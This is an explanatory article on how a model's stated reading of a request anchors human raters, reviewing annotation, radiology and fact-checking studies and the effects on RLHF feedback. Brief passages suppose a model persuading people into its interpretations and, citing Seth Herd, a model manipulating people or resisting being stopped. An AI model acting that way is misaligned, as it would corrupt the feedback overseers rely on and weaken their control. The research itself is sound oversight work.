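# Anchoring of human raters on a model's stated interpretation of their request

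## Asking a person to confirm what a model thinks they meant

An intent check is a step in which an AI system describes what it takes a request to mean, and a person accepts, rejects or corrects that description. People do the same for each other, as when a waiter reads an order back. The need comes up often with large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people write to them in everyday language, which leaves a lot out. Checking before the work starts lets the person catch a wrong guess with little wasted effort.

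Asking a person to confirm a model's interpretation works only if their answer accurately describes what they wanted. It may not always do so, because they read the model's guess before answering. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's judgments drift toward values they have just seen, an effect called anchoring.

Suppose a shop manager writes to an assistant, "Cut the customer list down for the spring mailing." She means "remove people who unsubscribed", but the model states its interpretation as "keep the 500 highest spenders". This is a reasonable guess, since mailings cost money and "cut down" sounds like a request for a shorter list. But if she accepts it and the model acts, the list will lose small customers who were happy to get the mailing and keep any big spenders who had unsubscribed.

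The person's prior intent is what she wanted before she saw the model's sentence, and the stated reading is the sentence itself. The two don't match. Only she is in a position to notice this, and she is now reading the model's sentence.

### How the check runs

Glassman (2023), in *Designing Interfaces for Human-Computer Communication*, describes the exchange between a person and an AI system as a loop. The person forms an intent and puts it into words. The system resolves any ambiguity in the words, sometimes by asking, and shows either the meaning it inferred or a preview of what acting on that meaning would do. The person compares this with what they had in mind. If the two differ, they reword the request or revise the intent itself, and the loop repeats until they are satisfied.

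In the mailing example, most of the error arises early. The manager's message leaves out her reason (these people asked us to stop writing), and the model adds a criterion and a number she didn't mention. The comparison step is meant to fix such errors, and Glassman describes it as the person "hopefully correctly" recognising whether the interpretation fits. People miss or misunderstand things on a screen. They also save mental effort by using rough rules of judgment so they can decide and move on.

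Whether a confirmation counts as success depends on which version of the person's intent it is measured against. Glassman holds that only the person can decide whether the system has understood them, since nobody else has the same access to their goals and preferences. But she means their final intent, after any revisions along the way, and on her account an intent may even begin as a reaction to something the system displayed. So if the manager reads "keep the 500 highest spenders", decides that she likes the idea and confirms it, the loop has succeeded by Glassman's standard, even though the model misread what the manager originally meant. That standard is acceptable for a designer who wants satisfied users, but it can't show how often the model understands requests, because a model that persuaded people to adopt its interpretations would pass every time.

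Once the manager has said yes, the model filters the list. Her answer can also become training data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a model to people's judgments of its outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: developers train a language model that can follow requests, collect human preferences to train a reward model (a second model that scores outputs by how well people would like them), and then optimise the language model against those scores. According to *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the preferences commonly come from comparisons in which annotators read a query and pick the better of two answers.

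Confirmations could be used in the same training process, with a "yes" counting in favour of the model's reading and a "no" against it. A mistaken "yes" about the customer list spoils one mailing, but training on it also nudges the model toward the same guess with later shop managers.

*Collaborative Theory of Mind* (Zeng, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, in which an assistant is trained to predict how the user would reply to its drafts. The assistant writes a draft, predicts the reply, and revises until a classifier labels the predicted reply as satisfied or it reaches the revision limit. The user sees nothing until then. The user's replies serve as training targets for the predictions. In these experiments, a second language model played the user, and the reward was based on how well the finished work scored on competition mathematics, coding and writing, minus a small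 penalty for the user's effort. A satisfied reply did not earn any reward by itself. But only the manager knows what the right customer list is, so there is no task score for that request, and the user's reply is almost all the assistant can learn from.

### Authors and outside raters

The manager is an example of an author, a rater who made the request and may therefore have a prior intent to compare with the stated reading. The annotators who supply RLHF data are often outside raters, who judge responses to another person's request. An outside rater never wanted anything from the customer list. He can have at most an independent reading, the interpretation he gives without having seen the model's, and that may be wrong too. For example, he might take "cut down" to mean dropping customers who haven't bought anything for two years.

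When the rater answers "yes", he is predicting what someone else meant, and the model's stated reading is fair evidence about that. A model trained on an enormous amount of text might well predict what shop managers tend to mean better than he can, so it can be sensible for him to move some way toward its reading. The manager may learn something about mailings from the same sentence, but it gives her no evidence about what she meant a minute ago, at least if she meant something definite.

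Researchers who test assistants can avoid anchoring by simulating a user and supplying the intended meaning in writing. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), a language model plays the user. It is told that it asked an ambiguous question and knows "exactly what you meant", and is given the intended meaning. It then answers YES or NO to whether the assistant's answer fits. This is a reasonable simplification for comparing assistants, but it leaves out the possibility that a human author could be anchored by the model's interpretation, because she has no written record of her intent to check it against.

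### Why people want the check anyway

The idea of having a model state its understanding so that a person can correct it predates today's assistants. In *MemPrompt*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2022) prompted GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to state its understanding of the task along with its answer. The model sometimes interpreted "What word is similar to good?" as a request for a similar-sounding word and answered "wood". A user who saw "homophone" in the stated understanding could reply that they wanted a synonym, and the system stored the correction and added it to later questions of the same kind.

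Their argument for this arrangement is good. A person who asks a question because they don't know the answer can still tell whether the model has understood it. The experiments did not test this on people, though. When GPT-3 gave a wrong answer, the correction came ready-made from the dataset, so nobody had to spot a misreading. Madaan and colleagues also warn that the model may state a wrong understanding and still give the right answer, or the reverse. They found such cases rare, but because they can happen, a person who confirms the model's reading can't be sure what the system will do.

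Acting on a wrong guess about what a user meant can also do harm. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its published account of how its models should behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). The precautions it recommends include working out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and asking clarifying questions as appropriate. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline from the document that is even closer to an intent check: "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate."

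In 2024, Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), proposed a much larger role for the check. He argued that the central goal of an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broadly human abilities that pursues goals on its own, should be to "do what I mean and check" rather than to follow a general specification of human values. Herd argued that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough, and that a system that follows instructions doesn't need such a specification because the person in charge can steer it as they go and stop it if they dislike where it is heading.

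Herd uses a good employee as his example of how to check instructions. When asked for a set of reports for the first time, the employee tells the boss which reports they will prepare, where the information will come from and when the work will be done. Even if the employee feels sure that the boss wants a vacation, they don't arrange a month's cover without asking. The employee judges accurately how uncertain an instruction is and checks accordingly. Herd estimated in passing that the language models of 2024 were more than 90 percent accurate at understanding what people mean, and thought that diligent questioning and reviews before major actions would help with the rest. But he also listed the danger that a system devoted to following orders might manipulate people into situations that suit it.

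By 2025 Herd had grown more cautious. He still thought following instructions was an easier target than human values, and that developers were even more likely to choose it, but he thought it was harder than he had supposed. A system whose training rewards completing the latest instruction has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it. People who know how to get around a model's safeguards could give it their own instructions. Developers would probably mix instruction-following with other aims, and a system with a memory might reinterpret the mixture over time in ways that are hard to predict. The scheme also depends on people, whom Herd called "notoriously unreliable systems". He was worried there about foolish and malicious instructions, but confirming a model's interpretation also takes human judgment, so the check can catch only the misunderstandings that people recognise.

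Versions of this check now appear in ordinary products. ChatGPT's deep research feature compiles reports from web sources. OpenAI tells users that the feature may ask questions to confirm their goals before it starts, and that they can review and edit its proposed plan. The plan states the model's interpretation of the request in many parts, so a user who changes one line in effect accepts the others.

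In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) observe that assistants increasingly ask questions before they answer. They suspect that a user who has answered such questions may feel understood and check the response less carefully, because in conversation a question and a reply signal that two parties understand each other well enough to go on. In their experiment, people who had answered the assistant's questions accepted more responses unchanged, including faulty ones. A stated interpretation goes further than an open question. When the assistant asks "Shall I keep the 500 highest spenders?" instead of "Cut it down how?", it supplies a reason that the manager would otherwise have to supply herself.

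Other interfaces act first and state their interpretation afterwards. *Say It or Grab It?* (Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rearranges a mixed-reality headset's display on spoken command. When the language model reports more than 80 percent confidence in its interpretation, the system makes the change immediately and says what it understood. When confidence is low, it asks for clarification. Of 988 commands from 24 participants, 10.4 percent needed clarification.

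The participants' next actions are harder to interpret. After the 781 commands that reached a concrete solution, they replaced the new setting with another in 32.4 percent of cases, fine-tuned it in 31.2 percent, and moved on to a different element in 27.7 percent. Elahimanesh and colleagues take moving on as a sign of acceptance. Some of the replacements presumably corrected misreadings, but others did not. One participant fixed a panel to their torso, found it impractical, and asked for the head instead. The system had interpreted the first command correctly, and the participant changed their mind. The two cases look alike in a bare log of commands, so even a correction isn't clear evidence of what the person wanted at the start.

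### Anchoring, and what else could produce a "yes"

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, described anchoring in numerical estimates. People often start from an initial value and typically adjust it too little, so different starting points yield different estimates. In one demonstration, the experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage themselves. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65.

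In an intent check, the manager similarly compares her own idea with one from outside, then answers. Because an interpretation isn't a number, anchoring is defined slightly more broadly here, as a shift in a person's judgment toward a value or answer they saw beforehand, compared with the judgment they would have made without seeing it.

A model's interpretation can anchor a person even when they correct it. Suppose the manager replies, "Top 500, but take out anyone who unsubscribed." She has corrected the model and probably feels that she got her way. But she hadn't originally intended a spending cutoff. She started from the model's interpretation and didn't adjust it far enough.

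The same reply could have many other causes. She might defer to the model because she thinks it knows more about mailings than she does. That trust should disappear if she learned that the interpretation was chosen at random. Subjects in the wheel-of-fortune experiment anchored on the number without such trust, since they had watched it come up by chance.

A manager who confirms a model's mistaken interpretation of her request might be saving effort, since accepting takes one click and correcting means writing a sentence. If so, making correction easier or rewarding accuracy should reduce mistakes. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in their task. This suggests that saving effort doesn't fully explain anchoring there, but a manager with a mailing to send is in a different situation from a laboratory subject and may well skim.

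Some people also tend to say yes to whatever a question proposes. If the question is reversed to "Have I got this wrong?", a habitual yes-sayer will reject an interpretation she would otherwise have accepted. Anchoring, by contrast, does not depend on a yes-or-no answer. Even if the manager had to rewrite the instruction from scratch, she might include a spending cutoff that she would not have thought of on her own.

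The differences matter because the remedies differ. A warning that the model is often wrong might stop people from deferring to it but do nothing for someone who never reads its interpretation. Counting confirmations doesn't distinguish these cases from each other or from those in which the model understood the request, so a high count may mean that the interpretations were accurate or that people were compliant. When the manager answers "yes", she may be reporting what she wanted when she wrote the request or agreeing with what the model has just told her.

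## How a suggested answer changes the labels people give

Suppose a hundred outside raters see the shop manager's message, "Cut the customer list down for the spring mailing", together with the model's interpretation, "keep the 500 highest spenders", and 85 of them accept that interpretation. We can't tell from that number alone whether the model influenced them, because 80 of them might have thought of a spending cutoff anyway, or only 20. To detect anchoring, an experimenter needs a baseline, which comes from asking similar people what the message means without showing them the model's interpretation.

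Researchers have run comparisons of this kind on annotation, in which people label texts or images so that researchers can count things or train models. Annotators increasingly start from a model's suggested label. They are outside raters, and the suggested label is a very short interpretation of someone else's words.

### The same quotes with and without suggestions

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about vaccine decisions and community support during the Covid-19 pandemic. Community workers had already written a list of 20 labels for the themes that came up, such as "Family & Friends" (as a factor in a health decision) and "Mistrust or Skepticism" (of the vaccine). Five crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, labelled each quote. They could tick as many labels as they thought applied,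 or none. The figures here come from the preprint, which reports 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350 annotators.

A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw the labels that GPT-4 had chosen, each in a different format. The plainest version listed the labels under the quote after the words "Suggested tags:". Another version introduced the same list with "Suggested tags from AI:". In the most forceful version, the suggested labels were already highlighted on the answer form. Each annotator worked in only one condition, so nobody in the control group had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

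The researchers counted a label as the crowd's choice if at least three of the five annotators ticked it. The crowd chose 40 percent of GPT-4's labels without suggestions and 81 to 87 percent with them, depending on the format. When all five annotators had to tick a label for it to count, the share rose from 8 percent without suggestions to 38 percent with pre-highlighted labels.

The quotes, GPT-4's labels and the online pool of workers were the same throughout, so showing people the suggestions is the obvious explanation for a difference of more than 40 percentage points. Telling them that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference, since both text versions fell within the 81 to 87 percent range. That is weak evidence against deference to AI in particular, but annotators who saw the plain "Suggested tags:" may have assumed that the researchers wrote the tags and deferred to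 them instead.

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote when they worked alone and 66 to 79 seconds when they had GPT-4's suggestions. Some of the extra time may have gone to answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which only the assisted groups had to do. In a partial replication with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston, assisted annotators were again no faster.

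But assisted annotators in the New York experiments reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of both the task and the community. Yet annotators failed 11.6 percent of the test questions mixed in with the quotes overall, with no significant difference between conditions. These questions were easy, and nearly everyone in a pilot had agreed on the answers, so they might not have revealed a subtle gain in understanding. Still, people's confidence after seeing a suggestion seems a poor guide to whether they would have given the same answer alone.

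### Grading a model with labels it suggested

Researchers often use human labels as an answer key for testing models. Their usual score, F1, combines two measures. Precision is the share of the model's labels that also appear in the key, and recall is the share of the key's labels that the model found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F1 score of 1 means that the model's labels match the annotators' labels exactly. Suppose the annotators put the label "Employers" on 10 quotes and the model puts it on 12, with 6 quotes in common. Precision is 6/12, recall is 6/10, and F1 is about .55. Now suppose the annotators see the model's labels before they start and put "Employers" on 12 quotes, 10 of which the model also chose. Precision and recall are both 10/12, so F1 rises to .83 even though the model's labels are the same as before.

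Schroeder and colleagues found an increase of about this size. GPT-4's average F1 on the New York quotes was .47 when measured against the unassisted crowd's labels and .79 when measured against the labels of annotators who had seen its suggestions as text. The average for Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model from Meta, rose from .44 to .79 when annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. GPT-4's score rose from .28 to .82 for the label "Trust, Rapport, & Relationships" but stayed at .81 for "Discussion of post-pandemic future", presumably because people and the model already largely agreed about that label.

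The two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted crowd. Llama scored .62 against GPT-4's labels. So a developer who checked one model's interpretations by asking the other would have been more reassured than one who asked people working alone.

Suggested answers inflate a model's score, which is a problem for anyone choosing a model, but they also change the conclusions people draw from the labels. Unassisted annotators found only 4 quotes in which someone based a health decision on data, making it the rarest of the three personal motives. Annotators who had seen GPT-4's suggestions found 19, and it tied for second place. A health department reading the assisted results might spend money on publishing more statistics.

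The unassisted crowd may not have been right, though. These annotators had only low to medium agreement in the pilot, and a majority of three out of five can be wrong. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that when people agree with each other and a model consistently differs, the model may be using a different concept. GPT-4 scored only .20 on "Health Education & Support" against the unassisted labels, so it may have interpreted the phrase differently from most of the annotators. It scored .76 against the labels people gave with its suggestions on the screen, and the label's meaning had moved closer to GPT-4's interpretation.

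Agreement between annotators is a poor safeguard against this effect. Researchers normally treat agreement as a sign that labels are reliable, because they assume that people who judge separately and reach the same answer are probably responding to the text. If the annotators have all read the same suggestion, they may be responding to the suggestion instead. For example, if two outside raters both accept "keep the 500 highest spenders" as the meaning of the manager's message, they agree perfectly, and a developer who scored the model's reading against their answers would conclude that the model had understood her, whether or not it had.

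### Experts and people who had been warned

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller study of experts, who had reason to hold strong views of their own, whereas crowdworkers labelling strangers' conversations have little. Four experts in international policy analysed interviews with prominent figures in Indian AI policy. Each expert assigned topics to the paragraphs of two interviews, one unaided and one with GPT-4's choices displayed. Every interview got one analysis of each kind.

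The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' average agreement with GPT-4 was .439 when they worked alone and .715 when they saw its labels (reported as 43.9 and 71.5 percent). For all four experts and all four interviews, agreement was higher when the experts saw the labels.

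The size of the increase varied widely. One expert went from .290 to .844 and another only from .596 to .622. Each expert read different interviews in the two conditions, so some of this variation may come from the material. The paper also reports a p-value of about 1 in 100 trillion, but that calculation treats every paragraph as independent evidence. Paragraphs labelled by the same person aren't independent, and there were only four people, so the consistent direction of the results is more persuasive than the p-value.

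Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts got much faster, going from 96 to 225 words a minute, excluding one expert whose session was interrupted. They may have become more efficient, or they may have thought less carefully about each paragraph than when they worked alone.

Before anyone in the same study assigned topics, the experts had to decide what the topics were, and this stage shows an effect that agreement scores don't measure. Two experts started from a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had produced, mostly merged and deleted items, and ended up with a joint list of 12. The other two started from nothing and ended up with 27. After a discussion, all four settled on 20 topics, 5 of which GPT-4's list didn't cover at all. One of these was "Policing & Surveillance", which the experts defended adamantly.

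With only two people on each side, temperament could explain the difference in length. But it's easier to edit a list than to notice what's missing from it. A manager who reads "keep the 500 highest spenders" may well notice that 500 is too few, but it takes more effort to notice that the sentence doesn't mention people who have unsubscribed.

*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested whether warning people about anchoring reduces it. Six analysts assigned topics to American school principals' improvement plans alone, with a model's suggestions, and with suggestions plus an explicit instruction to be sceptical of them because of possible anchoring. Their agreement with the model was 54.6 percent alone, 73.4 percent with suggestions, and 71.4 percent with suggestions and the warning. The warning removed about 2 of the 19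 percentage points that the suggestions had added.

The analysts also worked fastest when warned, at 90 words a minute against 74 when alone, which doesn't suggest close scrutiny. But they all went through the conditions in the same order, unassisted first and warned last, so practice might explain their speed and could also have affected their agreement with the model. Choi and colleagues avoided this problem by having two experts start with suggestions and two without.

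Akter and colleagues also report some evidence against anchoring. They compared how often analysts assigned each of 13 topics in the different conditions, found no statistically significant differences, and concluded that the analysts did not significantly over-rely on the model. The analysts could still have been anchored a good deal, because a topic can appear equally often in two sets of labels while being attached to different passages. Twelve plans are also too few to rule out moderate changes. The comparison is still somewhat reassuring for a school district that only wants to know how common each topic is.

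### Suggestions that researchers knew were wrong

More agreement with a model is good if the model is right. To test whether people also follow it when it's wrong, researchers need questions with known answers and suggestions they have deliberately made wrong.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of a suggested answer on 2,784 people, using a format that closely resembles an intent check. Participants saw a table from a company report, a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions "according to the AI", and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers had written the figures by hand. They based their conclusions on the last seven of ten tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

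How often people caught an error depended on what they had to do to catch it. They caught 82 percent of misspelled numbers, such as those with two confused digits, and about 77 percent of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. When they had to apply the definitions in the instructions to see that a figure didn't qualify, they caught 31 percent of the errors. A misreading of a request is usually more like this last kind of error, since the sentence looks fine and a rater has to think about the purpose of the request to see the mistake.

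The definitions were hard, and the study had no unassisted group, so it can't show how many of these people would have picked the wrong figure on their own. But they weren't simply agreeing with every suggestion. On one table where the suggested figure was correct but confirming it took specialist knowledge, only 21 percent of answers were right, so most people rejected a correct value.

Some participants saved effort by accepting the suggested figures. Half the participants had to type the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, and they marked fewer as wrong than those who only had to click. They missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 percent, against 66 percent). Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference, much as paying for accuracy did not reduce anchoring in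 Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. It also made no difference whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, though three early mistakes might have been expected to make people suspicious.

People's opinions of AI mattered more. About 1,200 participants had answered a survey about AI and automation a week earlier, and those with more favourable views missed more of the errors. Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people might explain the result. But the pattern fits deference, and it means the share of people who confirm a model's interpretation could depend on who is answering.

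Medical researchers call this kind of mistake automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

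These numbers are alarming, but they don't measure how far a wrong suggestion moved anyone from their own opinion. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers acknowledged they hadn't compared the results with readings done without AI. If inexperienced readers would have been right half the time by themselves, good suggestions raised their accuracy by about 30 percentage points and bad ones lowered it by about 30. The experiment can't separate these two effects. The review also cautions against applying its figures directly to practice, partly because the AI was simulated.

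Other studies have the same problem when they count mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, classifies an answer as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But this count includes trainees who would have made the same mistake without help, so it has to be compared with the number who make that mistake on their own.

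In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, once with a commercial AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart. The tool gave a false alarm on half of the scans. The researchers recorded how often the radiologists judged the falsely flagged spot to be "certainly" free of an aneurysm.

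| Readers | Correct ratings, right suggestion → wrong suggestion (Dratsch and colleagues) | Flagged spot rated certainly clear, no AI → AI false alarm (Kim and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the falsely flagged spots, compared with 9 when they read without the AI. Most of the ratings that went up with AI were for vessels that the same reader had confidently called clear when reading alone. Kim and colleagues had told readers to look at the AI's marks before the original images, the opposite of withholding the model's answer until the rater has judged.

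The tool also helped the novices, who found 69 percent of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. They might reasonably decide to trust it, and that would help them except when it raised a false alarm.

Experience protected readers in both studies, but much more in the aneurysm study. The very experienced readers there didn't change their verdicts at all, while the very experienced mammogram readers still made far more errors when the suggestion was wrong. The aneurysm study had only three very experienced readers, so the difference might be luck. It might also depend on what the expert can check. A neuroradiologist who knows what a harmless vessel loop looks like can recognize one in the image and reject a false alarm. Choi and colleagues' policy experts also knew their field, but that knowledge doesn't settle which topic a paragraph belongs under, and their labels moved a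 long way toward GPT-4's.

Radiologists can also follow a suggestion they don't believe. Two of the aneurysm readers said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. Their recommendation would then change but their opinion wouldn't, so counting only recommendations would make them look anchored.

A suggestion may also affect what people look at. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the median reader's cancer detection rate fell from 71 to 39 percent when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. Readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time. Similarly, someone who reads a plausible interpretation of a request might not reread the request itself.

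### Could the suggestions have taught people something?

People who agree more with a model may have learned from it rather than given up some of their own judgment. A new annotator who doesn't know what "Health Education & Support" covers could work it out from a few suggested examples. Schroeder and colleagues raise this possibility for their own annotators and leave it to future research.

The best evidence that a suggested answer changes people's labels comes from *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021). In this study, 21 social science students marked tweets about the German government's pandemic measures as supporting the measures, opposing them, mentioning them neutrally ("Comment") or having nothing to do with them ("Unrelated"). Seven students worked without suggestions. Another seven got suggestions from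 a language model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts, and the other seven got suggestions from a model that also learned from their own answers as they went.

The students with fixed suggestions accepted 73 percent of them in the first round and 72 percent in the second, so they didn't become more compliant. They changed 99 suggestions from "Comment" to "Unrelated", and these were often easy to judge. One tweet was about the fashion model Naomi Campbell wearing a protective suit on a trip. The suggestion model had apparently responded to the word "measures", but people could see at once that the tweet wasn't about government policy. The students also corrected 88 "Comment" suggestions to support or opposition, which sometimes meant recognising an opinion that the writer had only implied.

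Students given fixed suggestions were also more accurate and agreed with each other much more. On 60 tweets with expert labels, they got 91 percent right, compared with 71 percent for students working alone. The researchers concluded that suggestions improve the work of untrained annotators, who can still think critically about them.

The 60 test tweets came from the same expert-labelled set that the model had trained on, and its suggestions matched the experts' labels on 97 percent of them. A student who accepted every suggestion without reading the tweets would therefore have scored 97 percent, higher than the students who were paying attention. The increase in accuracy is real, but either learning or copying would produce it.

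The model was less reliable on new tweets, labelling 68 percent correctly when the researchers tested it on expert-labelled tweets held back from training. Rejecting more than a quarter of its suggestions therefore seems about right for a careful reader. But the new tweets the students labelled had no expert labels, so nobody knows whether the students rejected the incorrect suggestions. They may have corrected many mistakes and still accepted many others.

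Students working alone marked 34.6 percent of the new tweets as "Comment" and 40.1 percent as "Unrelated", while those with fixed suggestions marked 41.5 percent as "Comment" and 32.7 percent as "Unrelated". Despite all their corrections, the students with suggestions used "Comment" more, and the model tended to overuse that label, so the shift looks like anchoring. But the experts had also used "Comment" more than the unassisted students did, for 44.5 percent of their tweets, so the students may instead have learned from the suggestions to apply the category as the experts would.

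Beck and colleagues offer further evidence that the students learned from the suggestions. They trained new models on each group's labels and tested them on the experts' tweets. The models trained on the assisted students' labels did better, which the researchers took to mean that the suggestions had passed on the experts' knowledge. But the new models could have gained that knowledge even if the students hadn't, because the first model learned from the experts' tweets, the students accepted most of its suggestions, and the new models were trained on those accepted labels.

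A final round without suggestions would have helped to settle this. The students should have kept their advantage if they had learned how experts use the labels, and dropped back toward 71 percent if they had been relying on the suggestions. The comparison group would need to have labelled as many tweets alone, because people also improve with practice. The test tweets would have to be new to both the model and the students.

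Wrong suggestions provide another way to test whether people have learned from a tool or are just following it. Someone who has learned to recognise an aneurysm should be better at dismissing a false alarm, while someone who follows the marks on the screen will be misled. The inexperienced radiologists were misled, so the tool hadn't made them better judges of the flagged spots. Experiments on fact-checking assistance can use the same test because the claims are true or false.

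A third approach is to give people conflicting suggestions. An experimenter could tell a randomly chosen half of the annotators that a quote belongs under "Employers" and the other half that it belongs under "Civic Organizations". If each half tends to choose the label it saw, they can't all have learned the correct answer from the suggestion. This test works even if nobody knows the correct answer.

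### Why subjective tasks are harder

The first two tests require a correct answer, which subjective tasks often lack. In one of the New York quotes, a speaker praises an organisation called Phipps for its children's activities and says that people who come there get jobs. GPT-4 suggested "Employers", a label meant for cases where a workplace influenced someone's decisions about their health. The label seems a poor fit, but the excerpt is short and a reader could imagine a context in which it applies. An annotator who accepts it hasn't clearly made a mistake, whereas a radiologist who reports a harmless vessel loop as an aneurysm has.

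Removing the suggestions afterwards doesn't show whether they made annotators better at the task. If annotators keep using "Health Education & Support" in GPT-4's sense when they go back to working alone, the lasting change shows that they have learned how GPT-4 uses the phrase. But that usage may have replaced a good understanding of their own. Only someone with authority over the label, such as the community workers who wrote it, could say whether the annotators have improved.

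An ambiguous request is in some ways an easier case, because the manager may have meant something definite by "cut the customer list down", even though the outside raters don't know what it was. An experimenter could show half of them the interpretation "keep the 500 highest spenders" and the other half "drop anyone who hasn't bought anything for two years". If each half then favoured the interpretation it had seen, that would demonstrate anchoring or deference without anyone asking the manager what she meant. It wouldn't show which half had been led to the wrong interpretation, or whether both had. The manager could settle that, provided nobody had shown her either interpretation first.

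## What a supporting argument adds to the suggestion

In the mailing example, the model could write "Keep the 500 highest spenders." It could also write "You mentioned a budget, so you probably want to keep the 500 highest spenders." The longer version adds a justification to the same interpretation. A justification can expose a mistake. If the budget the manager mentioned was for new shelves, she can see at once where the model went wrong. But a justification can also make a wrong interpretation more convincing.

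People may follow an answer that comes with reasons even if the reasons have no effect on them. The New York crowdworkers saw GPT-4's labels without any reasons, and seeing the labels still doubled the share of them that they chose. To find out what reasons add, an experimenter needs at least four groups: one that works without help, one that sees only the model's answer, one that sees the answer with reasons, and one that sees the evidence behind the reasons but no answer. The last group shows whether the evidence is useful by itself.

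As with bare suggestions, the experimenter also has to separate the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong.

### Fact-checking with nine kinds of help

Experiments at Google DeepMind come close to this design. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked online workers to check sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to real users. In a typical case, a user asks why some lakes are green, Gemini explains that phosphorus and nitrogen feed algae, and the worker judges whether the sentence "These elements act as fertilizers for algae" is accurate. Raters trained in fact-checking supplied the correct answers.

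The workers' assistant was another version of Gemini, trained to check facts. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, explained what they implied about each claim, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by how often the usable runs agreed.

Across all 1,918 sentences, the AI's verdict was right 87.7 percent of the time, and individual workers without help were right 75.1 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for unassisted people. A sensible developer would hand those sentences to people, so the researchers tested which kind of help would serve those people best.

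They set up ten new groups, averaging about 72 people each. One group worked alone and got 67.3 percent right this time, the baseline for the comparisons below. Each of the other nine saw a different selection from the AI's output. In the table, "higher" and "lower" mean a statistically significant difference from that baseline.

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
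|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict alone | no clear difference | higher | no clear difference |
| Verdict and confidence | no clear difference | higher | lower |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | lower (about 45%) |
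| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no clear difference | 84% | lower |
| Opposing arguments for both verdicts | 64.9% | no clear difference | no clear difference |

People who saw the AI's quotations, reasoning and verdict scored 69.8 percent overall, hardly better than people working alone. The AI's argument raised accuracy from 71.3 to 86 percent when the verdict was right, but the overall score implies that accuracy fell to about 45 percent when the verdict was wrong, compared with 61.5 percent for people working alone.

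Quotations without reasoning or a verdict were the only kind of help that improved accuracy when the AI was right and did not reduce it when the AI was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI may sometimes have found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, so someone who saw only the evidence could still reach the right one.

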